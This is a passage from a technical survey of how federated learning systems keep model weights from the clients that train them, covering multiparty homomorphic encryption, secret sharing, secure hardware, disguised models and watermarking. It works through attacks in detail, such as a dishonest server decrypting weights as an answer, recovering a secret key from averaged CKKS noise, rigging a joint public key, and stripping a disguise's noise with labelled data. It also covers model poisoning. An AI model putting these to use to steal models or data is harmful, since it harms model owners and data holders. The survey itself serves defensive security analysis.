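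Commercial providers also have defences that an encrypted service lacks. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, recommends watching for suspicious prompts and accounts, subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers and sharing information between providers. Anthropic's early estimate, according to IBTimes UK, was that its new safeguards had cut the data that copiers obtained by 90 to 99%, after which some of them reportedly turned to OpenAI. A server that handles only encrypted queries can watch the accounts but can't search the prompts for signs of copying.

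### Passing off the weights as an answer

A dishonest server can submit the encrypted weights for decryption as if they were an answer. A malicious party could do this in Poseidon. Suppose the server has the encrypted weight from the one-neuron example, (4,393, 1,234), and clients A and B hold the key shares 15 and 22. The server tells them this ciphertext is the answer to a query. Leaving out the noise, A calculates 1,234 × 15 and returns the last four digits, 8,510. B calculates 1,234 × 22 and returns 7,148. The total is 4,393 + 8,510 + 7,148 = 20,051, whose last four digits, 0051, give the weight 0.51. Neither client has seen anything unusual.

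In HE-OFT, the helpers convert the result to the requesting client's key, so the server would normally need that client to collude with it to obtain the weights. One request could be enough to expose the entire head for AG-News, because its 3,076 weights fit in a single ciphertext, which has 16,384 slots.

Kanpak and colleagues prove that clients can't solve this problem by examining the ciphertext. A test that accepted encrypted labels more often than encrypted weights would distinguish between encryptions of two different messages, which secure encryption makes infeasible for anyone with too few key shares to decrypt. The client must therefore accept both about equally often. Since the system is useless unless the client accepts genuine labels, the client will accept the weights too.

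The proof applies to any system in which clients decrypt whatever the server presents and have no other information about where the ciphertext came from. In Yıldırım and colleagues' system, for example, the server is supposed to add noise to a copy of the model before the clients decrypt it. A dishonest server could leave out the noise, and the clients couldn't tell before decrypting the copy.

One remedy is to have a checker repeat the server's work. The HE-OFT server's calculation has no random steps, so a checker given copies of the encrypted head, the encrypted query and the public keys should get exactly the same ciphertext. This wouldn't be possible if the clients refreshed ciphertexts together, because they would use new random masks each time. The checker has to repeat the calculation for every query, since a single unchecked request could expose the head. This at least doubles the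 computation for each answer.

Verifiable computation would avoid the repetition. The server would attach a mathematical proof that the ciphertext resulted from the agreed calculation, and the clients would check it before helping to decrypt. HE-OFT includes neither remedy, so it protects the head only if the server is honest.

Dishonest clients are less of a threat to other clients' data. Kanpak and colleagues prove that, if the server is honest, dishonest clients learn practically nothing about an honest client's data beyond what the answers to their queries reveal. But the proof assumes that clients submit well-formed ciphertexts, and the system cannot enforce this.

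### How decrypted results can reveal the key

CKKS can also reveal the secret key through the encryption noise that remains in its decrypted results. BFV rounds this noise away.

The toy scheme shows how. When clients A and B sent their contributions to the server, the encrypted total was (8,094, 2,211) and the decrypted total was −99, or 9,901 in four digits. Someone who knows all these numbers can put them into the decryption formula:

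$$8{,}094 + 2{,}211 \cdot s = 9{,}901 \pmod{10{,}000}.$$

The only solution with at most four digits is $s = 37$, the secret key. If the result had been the exact sum, −100, the same calculation would have given 9,146, which is wrong. An attacker could guess the noise in the toy scheme, but a real ciphertext has thousands of coefficients, each with its own noise, so guessing every noise value is infeasible. Li and Micciancio published the attack on CKKS in 2021.

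The smudging noise that hides each client's key share also protects against this attack. The person who receives the total sees, for instance, −93 instead of −99, so solving the equation gives a wrong key.

But repeated decryption can remove this protection. If the clients decrypt the same ciphertext many times, with fresh noise each time, the average of the results approaches −99. HE-OFT is vulnerable to this because identical queries produce identical ciphertexts. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that a client working with the server could recover the key after about 500,000 repetitions. This is only a few times more than it takes to copy the Banking77 head from labels, and it would do more damage because the key would reveal the exact head and every client's separate contribution to it.

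They recommend that the server refuse duplicate queries and that the clients add much more noise. A label needs very little precision, so the noise can have a standard deviation of $2^{25}$ when the message has a scale of $2^{45}$. By their formula, the attack would then take nearly $10^{17}$ repetitions. In 150 tests with the extra noise, the clients always recovered the right label.

The version of HE-OFT that Kanpak and colleagues timed doesn't meet the conditions of its main security proof, so the proof doesn't establish that this version is secure. The proof covers a server that colludes with all but one of the clients, provided that everyone follows the protocol. It requires smudging noise about $2^{64}$ times as large as the noise already in the ciphertext. That much noise would be far larger than the message and would erase the answer, so a version that met the condition would need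 larger ciphertexts and take longer. Kanpak and colleagues don't know whether an attacker could exploit the shortfall in noise.

A dishonest client can also steal the key before training begins. The clients create the joint public key by adding up public shares, and the dishonest client can wait until all the others have published theirs. Suppose the other shares add up to 4,000, and the dishonest client has prepared a public key of 6,500 for which it alone knows the secret key. It publishes 2,500 as its own share, which brings the total to 6,500. It can then read everything the others encrypt with the joint key. The others would find out when decryption failed, but by then it could have read their uploads. To prevent this, every client first publishes a digital commitment, which fixes its share without revealing it, and the clients disclose their shares only after all the commitments are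 in. This takes one extra round of messages.

### Releasing noisy copies

Participants in encrypted training can't see whether the model is still improving, or whether one client's poor data is harming it. They may also want a readable model at the end. In October 2026, Yıldırım and colleagues proposed using differential privacy to meet both needs. The server adds random noise to a copy of the encrypted model, and the clients decrypt only that copy. Training continues on the original, which stays encrypted and free of the added noise.

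They compared this with ordinary federated learning in which each client adds noise to its update in every round. That noise affects all later training, because each round starts from the noisy model. The test used handwritten characters from 188 people, 100 of whom took part in training as separate clients. Five clients trained in each of 500 rounds. The table compares the two methods when the encrypted version releases only one noisy copy, at the end of training. Test loss measures the model's errors on new data. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

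| Noise level | Test loss, noisy updates | Test loss, encrypted training | Estimated $\epsilon$, noisy updates | Estimated $\epsilon$, encrypted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 9.13 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.09 | 7.26 | 4.32 |

The privacy parameter $\epsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one client's data can affect what others see. Apart from a small allowance for rare events, replacing that client's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. This factor is about 75 for 4.32 and about 1,400 for 7.26, so encrypted training did much better, although 75 is still a loose limit. Yıldırım and colleagues estimated both values of $\epsilon$ by testing how often an attacker could tell which of two datasets a client had used. The values are therefore not guarantees, and a better attack might give higher ones.

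Inspecting the model more often weakens privacy. At the lower noise level, inspecting a noisy copy in every round raised the estimated $\epsilon$ from 6.02 to 8.43, only slightly better than the 9.13 for noisy updates.

The study trained all its models without encryption because the privacy estimates needed 4,000 training runs, which would have taken far too long under encryption. A separate simulation with polynomial functions and CKKS noise gave almost the same loss as ordinary training in the later rounds. The network's layer sizes imply about 870,000 weights, more than four times as many as in the largest network that Hercules trained.

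The noise that the server adds to the model protects the training data but doesn't stop clients from stealing the model. Every client receives decrypted copies and can keep them, and a copy that works well enough to be useful is also worth stealing. Because the server adds the noise, it could also help a client subtract it exactly and recover the original weights. Yıldırım and colleagues' main analysis assumes that the server doesn't collude.

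Poseidon offers a different compromise, keeping the model encrypted and adding noise to each answer. This keeps the weights confidential, but every answer uses up some privacy. By the standard rule, the values of $\epsilon$ add up, so 100 answers with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 each give a total of 10. By contrast, clients can query a noisy model as often as they like without further loss of privacy, but they have a copy of the model.

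An owner can measure the model's accuracy without releasing a copy. The clients can test the encrypted model on examples they have set aside and decrypt only the number of correct answers. This can show that the model has got worse, but not which client is responsible. HE-OFT uses a similar test to choose between its two arrangements.

### Poisoned updates

Encryption helps a client poison the shared model, meaning damage it deliberately, as the attackers in FedThief do. If the honest clients' encrypted updates would change a weight by about −0.1 and the attacker's would change it by +5, the server adds up the ciphertexts without being able to see the outlier.

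The usual defences compare the updates and discard or limit the ones that look wrong, which takes many comparisons under encryption. For example, the server could replace the average of each weight with the median, which a few extreme values can't move very far. Sorting ten encrypted values takes 29 comparisons, and Kanpak and colleagues needed about 16 seconds for each comparison on one core, with the clients helping to refresh the ciphertexts. The digit-recognition network's 1.66 million weights fill 102 ciphertexts, so as a rough estimate, the sorting would take 13 hours per round.

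In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2024) have clients check their own models and prove the result. The server trains a reference model on a small set of trustworthy data. Each client must then show that its model is close to the reference and points in a similar direction.

Both conditions are necessary. If the reference model has the weights (0.3, 0.4), an attacker's model of (3, 4) points in the same direction but is ten times as large. Another attacker's model of (−0.03, −0.04) points in the opposite direction but is only 0.55 away from the reference. An honest client's model of (0.7, 0.8) is 0.57 away, so any distance limit that excludes this second attacker also excludes the honest client.

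The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the weights meet both conditions, so the server can verify this without seeing the weights. The proof must cover two or three multiplications for each weight, or up to five million for the digit-recognition network. The client does nearly all of this work, because the finished proof is short whatever the size of the model. Nie and colleagues describe the overhead as small. The method also works only if the server has trustworthy data and fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

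In this system, all the clients add the same secret random vector to their models before sending them to the server, and they use Paillier encryption only to agree on that vector. This is weaker than encrypting the models, because the server can subtract one client's masked model from another's to get the exact difference between the two unmasked models. Any client can also remove the mask from the global model and keep a copy.

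These proofs are hard to use with encrypted training, because a client can't prove that its weights are close to a reference if it can't read them. It would instead have to prove that it had done the encrypted training correctly, which is a far longer calculation. The proofs would be easier to use in HE-OFT, because its clients train readable heads before encrypting them. Kanpak and colleagues suggest each client could prove that its contribution is below a maximum size, but they haven't built this. Such a limit would reduce the harm one client can do but not prevent it.

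*FLSSM* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) relies on trusted supervisors instead of proofs. If someone attacks the global model, the supervisors can open the clients' individual models to look for the culprit. This avoids a computationally heavy check on every update, but it works only after the damage is done. The supervisors could also steal almost everything the encryption was protecting, because a client's model after one round of training is usually close to the global model.

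## What other methods hide the model, and what do deployed projects use?

Secret sharing, secure hardware and disguised models can also keep a model from the clients that train it, and all three are much faster than encrypted training. Secret sharing is safe only if certain parties don't collude, and secure hardware only if the client can't break into a chip on its own premises. A disguised model is safe only if the client can't repair it, and the published evidence for that is weak. With the HE features in widely available federated learning software, every client receives the model. The products that aim to stop clients from stealing it use secure hardware.

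### Arithmetic on shares

In secret sharing, each party holds a random-looking number called a share, and the shares add up to the hidden value. Multiparty HE splits the decryption key this way. Secret-sharing methods split the weights and data instead, so the parties can calculate with ordinary numbers rather than large ciphertexts.

To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplication needs a dealer, who picks two random numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives each party shares of $a$, $b$ and $ab$. To multiply a weight $w$ by an input $x$, the parties reveal $w-a$ and $x-b$, which disclose nothing because $a$ and $b$ are random. They then use the identity

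$$wx = (w-a)(x-b) + (w-a)\,b + (x-b)\,a + ab.$$

In this example, the weight is 0.5, stored as 50, and the input is 2. Each result keeps only its last four digits. The dealer picks 30 and 7.

| | Party A's share | Party B's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 7,321 | 2,729 | 50 |
| Input $x$ | 4,006 | 5,996 | 2 |
| $a$ | 1,010 | 9,020 | 30 |
| $b$ | 6,000 | 4,007 | 7 |
| $ab$ | 3,500 | 6,710 | 210 |
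| Result $wx$ | 8,450 | 1,650 | 100 |

The revealed differences are 20 and −5. Party A calculates 20 × 6,000 − 5 × 1,010 + 3,500 = 118,450 and keeps 8,450. Party B does the same with its own shares and also adds 20 × (−5), which only one party should include. The combined result, 100, stands for 1.00. Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers and an exchange of messages, so the main overhead is often network traffic.

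Comparisons, which HE handles badly, are easier with shares. *AriaNN* (Ryffel, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2020) uses function secret sharing. To test whether a hidden number $y$ is at most zero, the parties add a random mask $\alpha$ and reveal only $y+\alpha$. The answer is yes if this total is no larger than $\alpha$. The dealer has given each party a key that turns the total into a share of the answer without revealing $\alpha$. The comparison takes one message, while some earlier systems needed about ten rounds, and it fails less than once in a million comparisons. The network can therefore use ReLU and max pooling without polynomial substitutes.

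The main example in AriaNN is an AI company that wants to train its model on a hospital's data. Ryffel and colleagues rule out ordinary federated learning because the hospital could steal the model. Instead, the company and the hospital each hold a share of the weights and of the data, and train together. The hospital can't read the model without the company's share. Each side has to trust the dealer not to collude with the other.

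When several hospitals take part, the company trains with each one separately. According to Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, one hospital then collects the other hospitals' shares of the updates and averages them, while the server averages its own shares. If the server and that hospital colluded, they could read every update, which threatens the hospitals' data more than the company's model.

### FuSeFL's pairs of clients

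AriaNN's server has to take part in training with every client, which becomes slow when there are thousands of them. FuSeFL moves that work to pairs of clients:

1. Two servers each hold one share of the global model. One of them, which everybody must trust, sorts the clients into anonymous pairs.
2. In each pair, one client receives the first server's share of the model and the other client receives the second server's.
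3. Each client splits its data into two shares, keeps one and sends the other to its partner through the trusted server. The pair then trains the model using AriaNN's protocol.
4. Each client returns its share of the result to one of the servers. The servers average the shares they receive, and the next round begins with new pairs.

FuSeFL trained up to 13.6 times as fast as the multi-client version of AriaNN in a test with about 16,000 clients holding 46 MB of data each. It was up to 9.6 times as fast as WW-FL, which trains on shares held by clusters of servers and had 16 clusters in this test. The speed-up comes from parallel work, not from faster cryptography. A server with 16 processor threads can train with only 16 clients at a time, whereas FuSeFL's pairs all train at once. A group of ten hospitals would gain little, because such a server could handle all ten at once.

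The experiments ran on a single four-core machine, so the figures for 16,000 clients presumably involve extrapolation. Communication also took about twice as long as in AriaNN and 32 times as long as in WW-FL, because everything went through the trusted server. A slow connection between clients could erase much of the advantage.

With 16 clients, a small image network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits reached 99.0% or 99.2% accuracy, depending on whether each pair of clients trained on both clients' data at once or one after the other. AriaNN reached 99.2% without dividing the data among clients. MNIST images are easy to classify and the networks were small, and Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini report no accuracy figures for anything harder.

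The security assumptions are demanding. All clients must be semi-honest, the servers must not collude with each other or with clients, and the two clients in a pair must not collude. Anonymity is supposed to prevent collusion within a pair, but two hospitals that know each other could agree in advance to compare the model shares they receive, without disclosing any of their own data.

Colluding clients in different pairs may be able to read the global model, although Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini consider such collusion harmless. Their description of the protocol suggests that every pair receives the same two shares of the model, so any client with the first share and any client with the second could add them and read it. If the servers hand out the shares at random, two colluding clients would hold different shares in about half of all rounds and have a 97% chance of reading the model at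 least once in five rounds.

The servers could fix this by agreeing on a new random number for each pair, which one server adds to its share and the other subtracts. Only the two members of a pair could then combine their shares. With ten hospitals paired at random, though, any two would still be paired in one round out of nine on average.

### WW-FL's clusters of servers

Clients that never receive even a share of the model have nothing to pool with one another. *WW-FL* (Marx, Wehrle and colleagues, 2023) achieves this by moving training from the clients to servers. Each client splits its data into shares and sends them to a local cluster of servers, for example one in its own country. It can then go offline. The servers in each cluster train on the shares, and a group of global servers combines the clusters' models, which also remain in shares. After training, clients can query the model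 through a similar protocol, and the operators can limit the number of queries.

A client would need help from the servers to steal this model. The prototype uses two servers and a helper that acts as the dealer, so a thief who controlled both servers could read the weights. Unlike in ordinary federated learning, a malicious client can't submit a poisoned model, but it can still submit misleading data.

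Marx and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on the MNIST digits using cloud machines with GPUs. A round of five passes through the data took less than five minutes for a cluster of ten clients. Combining ten clusters' models took less than a second, and computing on shares changed accuracy by less than 0.1%.

The main objection to WW-FL is that the clients' data leaves their premises. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini argue that this contradicts the basic principle of federated learning and may break a hospital's rules, even though no single server can read the data. A firm that wants to protect its model may prefer WW-FL, while the hospitals whose data it needs may prefer FuSeFL.

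### A machine that its operator can't read

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The program inside works on unencrypted data at nearly full speed, but the computer's operating system and administrators can read only the encrypted memory. Before sending the program a secret, users can check which program is running through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.

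A client can therefore train a model on its own machine without being able to read it. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes how this works in FLARE, the company's federated learning software:

1. The model owner, or someone it trusts, builds a virtual machine that holds the training program and the weights on an encrypted disk. A separate key service keeps the disk's key.
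2. The client starts the virtual machine on its own computer. The processor takes a fingerprint of the start-up software.
3. A small program in that software sends the signed fingerprint to the key service, which compares it with the expected value.
4. If they match, the key service releases the key. The virtual machine unlocks its disk, carries out a similar check on the GPU and starts training on the client's data.

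The virtual machine has no login, and its firewall allows only connections on a fixed list. If the client alters the start-up software to save a copy of the weights, the fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key.

The protected area has to include the GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available TEEs are in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. Its own system keeps the model in a protected processor and sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. That is acceptable for proving that training met a privacy standard, which is the system's purpose, but a thief who controlled the GPU could read the weights it was working on. Newer NVIDIA GPUs avoid this problem. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the H100 and H200 protect their own memory and agree on a key with the processor to encrypt everything that passes between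 the two.

This encryption slows the system down only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% when a Llama model with eight billion weights produces answers, and almost none for one with 70 billion. The overhead may differ for training, but even if it were several times larger, it would be tiny compared with that of encrypted training.

### What secure hardware leaves to trust

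With secure hardware, the model owner must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the client. NVIDIA's design also assumes that the person who builds the virtual machine and the operator of the key service are fully trustworthy. The client needs some assurance too, because a program it can't inspect or modify will read its data. To provide this, FLARE runs only training code that the participants have approved beforehand.

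The virtual machine isn't completely sealed from the client, who can change a folder of local settings before it starts and read its log files afterwards. The drive with the client's data is also unencrypted by design. If the training program wrote weights to the log or to that drive, the client could copy them.

NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* lists several ways in which an attacker could still get the model:

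- by changing the program before the virtual machine starts, if attestation doesn't cover the whole program;
- by exploiting a bug or a hidden back door in the program;
- by reading a copy of the weights that the program has saved to the host computer's disk;
- by a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from signs such as timing or power consumption.

Side-channel attacks matter more here than in an ordinary data centre. A cloud company has a reputation to protect and little interest in one customer's model, whereas a client that wants to steal the model has the machine in its own building and can experiment on it for as long as the project lasts. One successful attack gives it the exact weights. With multiparty HE, the client's machine never holds readable weights.

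### Rescaled weights

The owner can disguise a model without special hardware by changing its weights before sending them out. *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier method that multiplies the weights by secret random factors and adds noise to the last layer. The client trains on the disguised model, and the server uses the secret numbers to calculate what the updates would have been for the real one.

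The factors cancel out between layers. Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU neuron, with an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.8. An input of 2 gives a hidden value of 1 and an output of 0.8. If the server multiplies the first weight by 4 and divides the second by 4, the weights become 2 and 0.2. The hidden value is now 4, but the output is still 0.8. This works because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

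The rescaled network gives the same answers as the original, so a thief doesn't need to know the factors. Only the noise in the last layer makes the copy less useful. If the server adds noise of 0.3 to the second weight, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5, the output becomes 4 × 0.5 = 2 instead of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The published equations suggest that a client could remove this noise too. They add the same secret constant to all the weights that lead into a given output, so a network with ten outputs has only ten unknown constants. The error in each output equals its constant times the sum of the last hidden values. The client can see those values, so if it has labelled data, it can estimate the error and divide by the sum to estimate the constant. In the example, if the client's records give 0.9 as the correct answer, it would estimate the constant as (2 − 0.9)/4 = 0.275, close to the true 0.3. More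 records or a more accurate model would improve the estimate.

The earlier method comes with a theorem that a client learns nothing about the true model "except for the information deriving from its input". That exception may cover this attack, because the attack would use the client's input. Until someone has tested the disguise against clients that use their own labels, a model owner shouldn't rely on it.

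The scheme's speed is more convincing. Yang and colleagues report that rival schemes took from 200 to over 1,000 times as long to reach the same accuracy. At a strict privacy setting ($\epsilon = 1$), their scheme lost less than 6% in accuracy compared with ordinary federated learning, while the others lost up to 20%. That loss comes from the noise protecting the clients' data, because the server can remove the disguise exactly.

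### Masked and rounded weights

Another approach is to damage the clients' copy of the model. *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FedQSN. The server zeroes some columns of each weight matrix for all clients throughout training, and zeroes further columns for each client in each round. It then rounds the remaining weights to a few bits. At two bits, each weight in a block of 256 becomes zero or plus or minus the largest value in the block. After training, the server restores the columns it hid from all clients.

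The tests compared the owner's final model with the best copy that a client received. The table gives results for GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, on writing restaurant descriptions, with a tenth of the columns masked at each stage. BLEU measures how closely a text matches reference answers. The model trained with ordinary federated averaging scored 56.4.

| Bits per weight | Owner's model (BLEU) | Client's copy (BLEU) |
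|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |

So the settings that keep the owner's model close to normal also give clients a fairly good copy. The protection is also erratic. With two bits and the same amount of masking, the client's copy scored 24.7 in one experiment, 40.0 in another with fewer clients, and 46.4 in a third. In one case from the comparison of masking levels, hiding more columns from each client raised its copy's score from 27.2 to 40.6.

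Xu and colleagues also measured how similar the client's weights were to the owner's, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. FedQSN scored 0.805 and an earlier method 0.995. Neither these scores nor the BLEU scores measure how good the copy would be after a thief repaired it. A client sees about 81% of the columns in one round, but the columns hidden only from that client change each round. A client that combined copies from two rounds would have about 89% of the columns, and could then train replacements for the rest on its own data.

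### Smaller stand-ins

The owner can also give clients a smaller model instead of the real one. In offsite tuning, the server compresses the middle of a language model and sends it to the clients with a few trainable layers, often the first two and the last two. The clients train only those layers, and the server puts them back into the full model.

*FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federated form of offsite tuning improved the full model only slightly. The experiments used the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, cut to half its size for the clients. Offsite tuning raised accuracy on four language-understanding tasks from 54.9% to 58.3%, while training the full model on pooled data reached 88.6%.

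FedProxy lets clients train the whole stand-in. The server first runs public text through the model and measures how much each block of layers changes the direction of the numbers passing through it. It removes the blocks that change them least and sends out the others. After training, it copies the updated blocks back into their places in the full model. In tests where each client had part of the same dataset, the results were as follows:

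| Model | Who has it | Question answering | Language understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, before training | Owner | 46.0% | 54.9% | 50.5% |
| Stand-in, before training | Owner and clients | 22.4% | 52.1% | 37.3% |
| Stand-in, after training | Owner and clients | 42.6% | 86.0% | 64.3% |
| Full model, after training | Owner | 59.4% | 80.4% | 69.9% |

A thief would take the stand-in after training, when it is much better overall than the owner's original model and beats the owner's improved model at language understanding. It also has half as many weights, so it takes less compute to run. The owner's improved model is clearly better only at question answering. Fan and colleagues argue that the stand-in poses little risk, but they base this on its weakness before training.

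The stand-in also consists of real blocks from the owner's model, so every client receives about half of the secret weights at the start. The FedProxy paper says its protection only reduces exposure, with no formal guarantee. That might be enough for an owner who mainly wants to protect the full model's wider abilities, but not for one whose commercial advantage lies in the tasks the clients are training for.

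### Trust, accuracy and cost compared

The table compares these methods with multiparty HE. The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how much accuracy each method loses.

| Method | What a client can read | Who could still take the model | Accuracy lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted training with multiparty HE | Nothing | All the key holders together | 0.6 to 3.2 points in Poseidon | At least a thousand times slower |
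| Secret sharing | Nothing | The holders of matching shares, often only two parties | Under 0.1% in WW-FL | Heavy traffic |
| Secure hardware | Nothing, if the chip and program are sound | Anyone who breaks the chip or program, builds the virtual machine or controls the key service | None | Under 7% for running a model, plus special hardware |
| Rescaled weights | A disguised model | Probably any client with labelled data | None from the disguise | Close to ordinary training |
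| Masked and rounded weights | A damaged copy | Any client that can repair the copy | About 1 BLEU point on average | Close to ordinary training |
| Smaller stand-in | About half of the real layers | Every client, in reduced form | 7 to 8 points in FedProxy | Clients train a model half the size |

For a large language model whose weights must stay secret, secure hardware is the only practical choice in this table. Encrypted training is too slow, the published training results for FuSeFL and WW-FL cover only small networks, and the other methods reveal something worth stealing. For a small model, multiparty HE protects against more combinations of colluding parties than secret sharing, but is slower.

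### HE in federated learning software

The HE features in common federated learning software protect the clients' data, not the model. NVIDIA explains that in its version the server has no key, while the clients decrypt the combined weights and continue training. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption* reports that encryption added only about 20% to the training time of a network that outlines the spleen in medical scans. IBM's *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* describes the same arrangement for its platform, where only the participating parties can decrypt the model.

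Two example programs on the website of Flower, another federated learning framework, differ in who decrypts. In one, the clients decrypt the combined weights, as with NVIDIA and IBM. In the other, a small demonstration with made-up updates, the server decrypts the total.

All of these are forms of encrypted aggregation, so they don't stop a client from keeping the model.

### Products that use secure hardware

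NVIDIA offers the sealed virtual machine as a defence against theft by clients. Its documentation recommends the version that runs on the participants' own computers when a valuable model "must be protected from all participants", and the version on Microsoft's Azure cloud when partners trust each other with the training code and mainly want to protect their data.

NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* lists the theft protection as a technical preview, and users have to ask the FLARE team for the scripts that build the virtual machine. It works only with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so a hospital with other equipment would have to buy new machines to take part. NVIDIA plans to add support for Intel processors in the fourth quarter of 2026.

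NVIDIA also has a design for using finished models at a customer's site. The provider keeps the keys to the encrypted model and, according to NVIDIA, releases them only after attestation. A model owner could combine the two designs so that clients never have readable weights during or after training. Clients could still try to copy the model from its answers.

Other companies use similar hardware mainly to protect data. Duality sells a system, built on FLARE and the main cloud providers' secure hardware, that it says lets organisations train models together without moving sensitive data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes Google's new system, in which phones and other devices upload encrypted data to TEEs on the company's servers. Each upload is tied to a list of programs that may process it, and outsiders can inspect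 these programs in a public log.

Google designed the system to guarantee differential privacy, but it also affects model theft, because devices no longer need a copy of the model in every round if the servers do the training. The devices would still receive a copy if Google put the finished model on them.

Many projects between organisations rely on contracts instead, as the interviews by Kuo and colleagues showed.

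## Can a stolen model be traced to the participant who leaked it?

The owner of a stolen model can sometimes trace the leak if each client received a slightly different copy. The best methods need a server that can read the model, so they conflict with encrypted aggregation. Methods that work with encrypted updates can usually prove only that a model came from the federation, not which client leaked it.

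All but one of these methods use watermarking, which hides a secret mark in the model. Watermarking is a fallback for projects whose clients must hold a readable copy of the model. Tekgul, Xia and colleagues (2020) proposed the first watermarking method for federated learning in *WAFFLE*, arguing that hiding the weights with HE could cause long delays and heavy traffic.

### Marks in the weights and marks in the answers

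A mark can be stored in the model's weights. For example, the signs of 80 secretly chosen weights can encode an 80-bit message. To check for the mark, the owner needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief who sells access online won't hand over.

The owner can instead train the model to give preset wrong answers to a few secret inputs, called triggers. The owner can then check for this mark using only ordinary queries. An unrelated model with ten classes that answers at random has a one in ten billion chance of matching all the preset answers to ten triggers. The owner has to register the triggers with a date beforehand, because anyone can search a model for inputs with strange answers and claim to have planted them.

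If all clients' copies have the same mark, it can prove ownership but can't identify the leaker.

### WAFFLE and FedRight

WAFFLE gives all clients the same mark. The server creates images of random noise and adds a pattern to each, with a different pattern for each class. It trains the starting model on these images, then retrains the global model on them after every round of averaging. It repeats the retraining because a mark added only at the start fades within several rounds, and one added only at the end would be missing from the previous round's model, which is nearly as good and which clients already have.

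Tekgul and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs, with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The mark reduced accuracy by 0.17% and added 3.2% to the computation. It survived fine-tuning and pruning as long as no more than 10% of the clients worked together to remove it.

FedRight, a method by Chen and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged and records a fingerprint of its existing behaviour. The server takes images unrelated to the task, such as faces for a model that reads digits, and alters them slightly to mislead this particular model. It then trains a detector model to recognise the pattern in the model's answers to these images. If the detector also recognises a suspect model's answers, the owner can claim that model. Every client has the same global model and therefore the same fingerprint, so this doesn't identify the leaker either.

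### The conflict with encrypted updates

In encrypted aggregation, the server has only ciphertexts, so it can't retrain the model in ordinary software, which WAFFLE requires, or calculate the answers that FedRight records. Doing the same work under encryption is difficult because the usual marking methods rely on functions that aren't polynomials, as Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues (2024) explain in *A White-Box Watermarking Modulation for Encrypted DNN in Homomorphic Federated Learning*.

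Their paper describes a way for the server to mark the weights of an encrypted model. *FedCrypt* (2024) describes another, which lets the server and clients jointly prove ownership. It trains a function that reads the mark from the network's internal values as the network processes trigger inputs. Both papers report that a server can mark a model it can't read, with results about as good as for unencrypted models.

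Identifying the leaker would require a different mark in each client's copy of the model. In principle, a server could add a different pattern of tiny changes to each encrypted copy, since adding to a ciphertext doesn't require the secret key. The owner would still need the leaked weights to look for the pattern.

*Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes how a client can mark its encrypted update and later show that the server included the update in the total. The mark is evidence that the client contributed to the model, but it doesn't identify who leaked it.

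### Marks added by clients

Clients can read the model, so they can add watermarks even when the server can't. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (2022) has one client do this. According to *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2023), that method builds on an earlier one in which the client that started the project, called the initiator, trains its local model to give a preset answer to noise images.

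The initiator may not take part in every round, so it multiplies the weights it sends by $N/n$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number selected per round. With ten clients and five selected per round, it doubles them. This is supposed to have roughly the same effect as taking part in every round. Attackers use the same technique to plant a hidden behaviour. A server that could read the updates might reject the oversized one, but encryption prevents the server from noticing it.

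The 2022 method replaces the plain noise with patterns generated from a secret key, which makes it harder for a rival to forge a set of triggers. In the original scheme, a trusted arbiter checks the initiator's ownership claim. Only the initiator can make one, so the other clients have no proof of their own. The mark still supports the initiator's claim if the initiator is the one who leaks the model.

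FedIPR lets every client add its own marks to the model. Each client creates triggers using a small network trained on its own data, and hides a message in a secret location in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them. The client adds both during local training, through an extra penalty in the error that training reduces. Any client can then prove that it helped train the model without revealing its secrets to the others.

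FedIPR's design suggests that it can't identify a leaker, because averaging puts all the clients' marks into the one model that everyone receives. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists FedIPR as traceable, but Liang and Wang don't.

### FedCIP's lists of suspects

Liang and Wang designed FedCIP to identify leakers without letting the server read the model. Training proceeds in cycles of one or more rounds. The server chooses some of the clients for each cycle, and they replace the previous cycle's mark with a new one. A leaked model's mark shows which cycle it came from, and therefore which clients could have had it. A client that leaks models from several cycles will be among the suspects for each one.

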